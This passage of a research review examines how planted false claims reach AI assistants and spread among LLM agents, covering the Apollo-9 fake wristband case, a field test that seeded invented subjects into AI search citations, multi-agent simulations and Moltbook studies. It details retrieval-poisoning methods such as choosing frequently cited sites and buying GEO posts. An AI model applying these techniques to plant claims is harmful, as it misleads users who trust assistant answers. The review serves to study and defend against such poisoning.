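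### Costs of correction

Any of these measures can suppress true statements. MemTX loses belief 4 in the library example, and the stricter admission rules in the Correlated Promotion Benchmark kept out most true claims along with the false ones. Operators can limit the damage by retiring entries instead of erasing them. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, a system that keeps old versions but leaves them out of ordinary searches. If a correction is wrong, operators can restore the entry. The stored copy could also help them recognise a false claim if it returns, although an agent that requests old versions may read the false claim again.

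An attacker could also use a powerful correction channel. The notice in Yu and colleagues' experiment gave the platform's verdict without evidence, yet it had the largest effect of the four measures. A false notice about a true claim might work just as well, but the researchers didn't test this because they sent notices only about false claims. Rollback adds to the danger because withdrawing one true entry can remove everything derived from it.

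Systems can restrict which sources may overrule an entry. When two current records conflict, MemTX prefers the one whose source has the higher assigned authority. If different sources have equal authority, it refers the conflict to the user. This protects the memory only if the authority ratings are right. In the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, false labels defeated the source-type gate.

A successful correction may also leave agents with no answer. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, acceptance fell to 27.8%, but that figure doesn't show how many of the other agents rejected the claim and how many became uncertain. In Yan and colleagues' study, late-arriving observers prevented false majorities but didn't produce more true ones. In scripted tests with long chains of derived beliefs, MemTX withdrew everything it should have, but two cases ended without a replacement for the final belief. A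 hiker who asks what removes lead is safer with an uncertain answer than with a confident recommendation of a filter that doesn't exist, but still needs a tested alternative.

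## What is known from deployed systems

Journalists and researchers have shown that planted articles can put a nonexistent product into the answers of commercial AI assistants. There is no comparable evidence of false claims passing between publicly deployed agents.

### The nonexistent wristband

In March 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed on its annual consumer-rights programme how planted false claims can affect AI models' recommendations. Reporters from its parent, China Media Group, invented a smart wristband called the Apollo-9 with impossible features such as quantum-entanglement sensors. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026), a China Daily article, reports that they published more than a dozen promotional articles through a system called Liqing, and that two AI models began recommending the wristband within hours. TechRepublic's *China Probe*, which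 relays the South China Morning Post's report, adds that both models ranked it among the top choices. The broadcast did not name the models.

According to the China Media Project (2026), an industry insider bought the software openly online and ran it at CCTV's request. It produced reviews by fictional customers and endorsements by nonexistent experts. The false claim therefore came from a journalistic test rather than from a company promoting a product.

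Chatbots were recommending the Apollo-9 to some users a day after the broadcast, according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026), although most chatbots later said the product wasn't real. ByteDance said such systems did not affect its chatbot, Doubao. Alibaba said they did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model. Alibaba's statement does not address whether Qwen repeats what it finds in search results.

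The technique is a form of generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of writing and placing web content so that AI assistants find and cite it. Misuse of GEO continued after the exposure. In June, Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) reported that providers had mostly changed how they described their services, and that the publicity had made more people aware of the trade. By August, Caixin Global (2026) described the risk of abuse as growing sharply.

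Press reports often call planting false claims "data poisoning", a term that covers both false text in a model's training data and false text that the model finds when it searches. If a planted claim affects a model's answers within hours, the model probably found it by searching, because retraining a large model takes much longer.

The case shows that false claims can be planted, retrieved and used, and it provides some evidence of persistence and correction after the broadcast. It has no equivalent of agent B in the Tarnwick example, which accepts a claim partly because other agents did and then writes its own review. The assistants answered their users separately, and none of the reports describes one assistant persuading another. The reports also don't include the number of questions the reporters asked, so the acceptance rate is unknown.

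### Field tests with invented subjects

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong et al., 2026) measured how often ten AI search services picked up planted material. The researchers first recorded which websites each service cited most, then used ordinary accounts to publish articles on such sites. The articles contained distinctive phrases and numbers that had not appeared before in the services' answers or in web searches, so the researchers could attribute any later appearance to the articles. They asked every service the same questions each day for a week.

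| Subject of the articles | Services that cited one within a week | Later answers citing one (%) | Later answers repeating a planted detail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9 | 32.2 |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4 | 4.7 |
| Opinion on an existing subject | 3 of 10 | 18.8 | 3.5 |

The last two columns count only answers given on or after the day a service first cited an article. Across all services and days, 17.5% of answers cited an article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. An answer can repeat a detail but present it as doubtful, so these figures are not acceptance rates.

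The researchers repeated the test with ten more invented subjects and three posts on each. Nine of the ten subjects turned up in at least one service, and 28.8% of all answers contained a planted detail.

Doubao was among the most responsive services, despite ByteDance's statement. Once it had cited an article on the invented concept, it repeated planted details in 65.7% of its answers. Liu and colleagues also paid a GEO provider $14 to promote an invented research topic. The provider published 13 posts within 28 minutes, and within an hour of delivery Doubao cited one of them and repeated its planted details.

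The choice of website mattered more than the number of posts. In five paired comparisons, a single article on a frequently cited site always appeared in answers first. On rarely cited sites, the best result took 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog went uncited for a week. Yet *Poisoning AI Training Data*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, quotes a journalist who used only a personal website to publish an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. An established site may have an advantage over a new one, but the two tests differ in too many ways to tell.

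After 11 days, Liu and colleagues deleted the articles used in their first test. Doubao kept citing the deleted pages about the invented concept for the remaining four days of observation, probably because of cached copies or a search index that updated slowly. In the simulated withdrawal experiment, the planted articles stayed online.

### The closest simulated counterpart

In the recommendation test by Yu and colleagues, as in the wristband case, the request for advice doesn't mention the invented item. The table compares, in percent, how often agents named the item with how often they accepted the claim in the main experiment.

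| Model | Accepted the claim | Named the item, earlier evidence only | Named the item after a new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0 | 15.6 | 13.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2 | 15.3 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.3 | 35.5 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.7 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.3 | 45.0 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7 | 65.0 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.0 | 75.8 | 72.6 |

Claude Opus 5 accepted more claims than Claude Sonnet 5 but recommended the invented items no more often. The lower recommendation rates don't prove that agents doubted the claims, because each answer had room for only three names. An agent that believed a pop group had seven members, one of them invented, would include the invented one 43% of the time if it picked three at random. The columns also cover different sets of claims, since the recommendation question applied to only 260 of the 540 claims.

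The agents had already spent ten rounds on the claim and had notes about it, whereas a shopper's chatbot usually starts with no notes or earlier exposure to the claim. Honest agents had also written some of the articles, while in the wristband case one person used one program to produce them all.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, is the obvious place to study how false claims spread between agents outside the laboratory. Its home page has listed more than 2.8 million agents and 12 million comments, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). But no published study appears to trace a false claim from agent to agent there. Researchers have followed themes and keywords instead. A person may also have written or dictated an agent's posts, a problem that simulations avoid.

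Some studies do not account for human involvement. For example, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users in the interaction loop. That is hard to reconcile with evidence collected in *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026). Security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and journalists found that people could post directly as any agent.

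Li tried to separate the two kinds of activity by timing. Agents on Moltbook typically wake on a schedule, every four hours or more, while people intervene at irregular times. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation:

CoV = (standard deviation of the intervals between posts) / (average interval)

An account that posts at intervals of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 0.18. One with intervals of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours has the same average interval but a CoV of 1.44. Li classed accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. The remaining 82% of all accounts had fewer than five posts, too few to classify.

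Li's main check used a shutdown of the site, after which operators had to log their agents in again. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall, which Li attributes to people reconnecting the agents they were actively using. But Li also reports that the share of regular accounts rose to 47.9% in the days after the restart and attributes this to scheduled agents needing no manual login, which contradicts the first explanation. Regular timing also shows only that a schedule triggers the posts, since an operator could still have dictated their content.

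Li then searched for the first appearance of six themes that had made headlines, including machine consciousness and a mock religion about crustaceans. None began with a clearly regular account. On average, 91% of the material on these themes was in top-level posts and 9% in replies. These results show who posted first, but not which agents picked up a theme from which others.

Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, argue that nobody can identify the origin of a single post from public data, because an operator could have privately told the agent to write exactly that text. A reaction that comes too quickly for a person to have typed instructions is a partial exception.

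Zerhoudi and colleagues studied how mentions of 47 technical capabilities, such as trading or Python, spread across Moltbook's communities. They estimated a reproduction number as 1/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of agents that mentioned a given kind of capability, out of those that mentioned any. For tools with both harmless and harmful uses, *f* was 71.7%, which gives 3.53. They acknowledge that this formula gives a number above 1 whenever any agent mentions that kind of capability, so the result isn't evidence of spread.

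Their second test is more informative. They shuffled the timestamps of the mentions 1,000 times while keeping the record of which agents posted in which communities. The real timing differed from the shuffled versions for harmless and dual-use capabilities, but not for risky ones such as software exploits. Either agents reading each other's posts or operators giving their agents similar instructions could produce this pattern. Also, mentioning a tool does not necessarily mean that an agent has accepted a false claim about it.

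It would matter little whether a person directed the first agent to make a planted claim, since experimenters do that too. It is harder to show that the agents repeating the claim weren't told to. Researchers could plant a distinctive phrase, as Liu and colleagues did, but they would also need records of what each agent read and what its operator had told it. Moltbook's public posts and comments don't include these records.

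### What the simulations leave out

Most simulations make every agent consider the claim in every round, which probably inflates the spread. The agents in the simulated web search for the exact claim. On Moltbook, by contrast, agents rarely stay with a subject. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post instead of to another comment, and that only 1.09% of the comment links between agents ran in both directions. Asking an agent to accept or reject a claim may have a smaller, opposite effect on the spread, because it invites scrutiny. An agent that reads the same claim in passing might adopt it more easily.

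Experiments with small groups overstate the share of agents that one planting agent can reach through messages. In the experiment by Men and colleagues, the peak share of false answers fell steeply as groups grew. Group size seems to matter less when agents share a store, since acceptance in the simulated web was almost the same with nine honest agents as with five. But small simulations understate how many people a planted claim could reach. Doubao had about 155 million weekly users in December 2025, and any of them could receive an answer based on the same planted article.

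Using one model for the whole group mainly inflates agreement. With Claude Opus 5, the five honest agents unanimously accepted nearly half of the claims. If each had decided independently at the average rate, they would have unanimously accepted only about 2%. A group with different models would probably fall between these figures, because its members would still read the same articles. Its average acceptance could be higher or lower, depending on the models used. Yu and colleagues' mixed-model test doesn't settle either question, because they changed only the planting agent's model and the honest agents still shared one.

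Short runs probably understate how many agents encounter a claim, because over months new agents arrive and every search is another chance to find a planted article. They may also overstate how long individual agents retain the claim, because over time programs rewrite notes, other material accumulates and corrections appear. Liu and colleagues observed the services for only 15 days, so their field test can't show which effect is stronger.

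A test that starts with a store containing nothing against the claim overstates acceptance of falsehoods that people have already discussed or refuted. The weak results for the opinion articles in the field test are consistent with this, although those articles also differed from the others in ways besides the amount of existing discussion. For a newly invented product, such a store is realistic until someone exposes the product as fake. In the wristband case, the broadcast and the news coverage contradicted the claim, and most chatbots then changed their answers.

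A planted article is also unusually easy to find on the simulated web, because that web has few genuine pages and ranks pages by their text alone. On the real web, an article competes with far more material, and whether a service cites it can depend on which site carries it.
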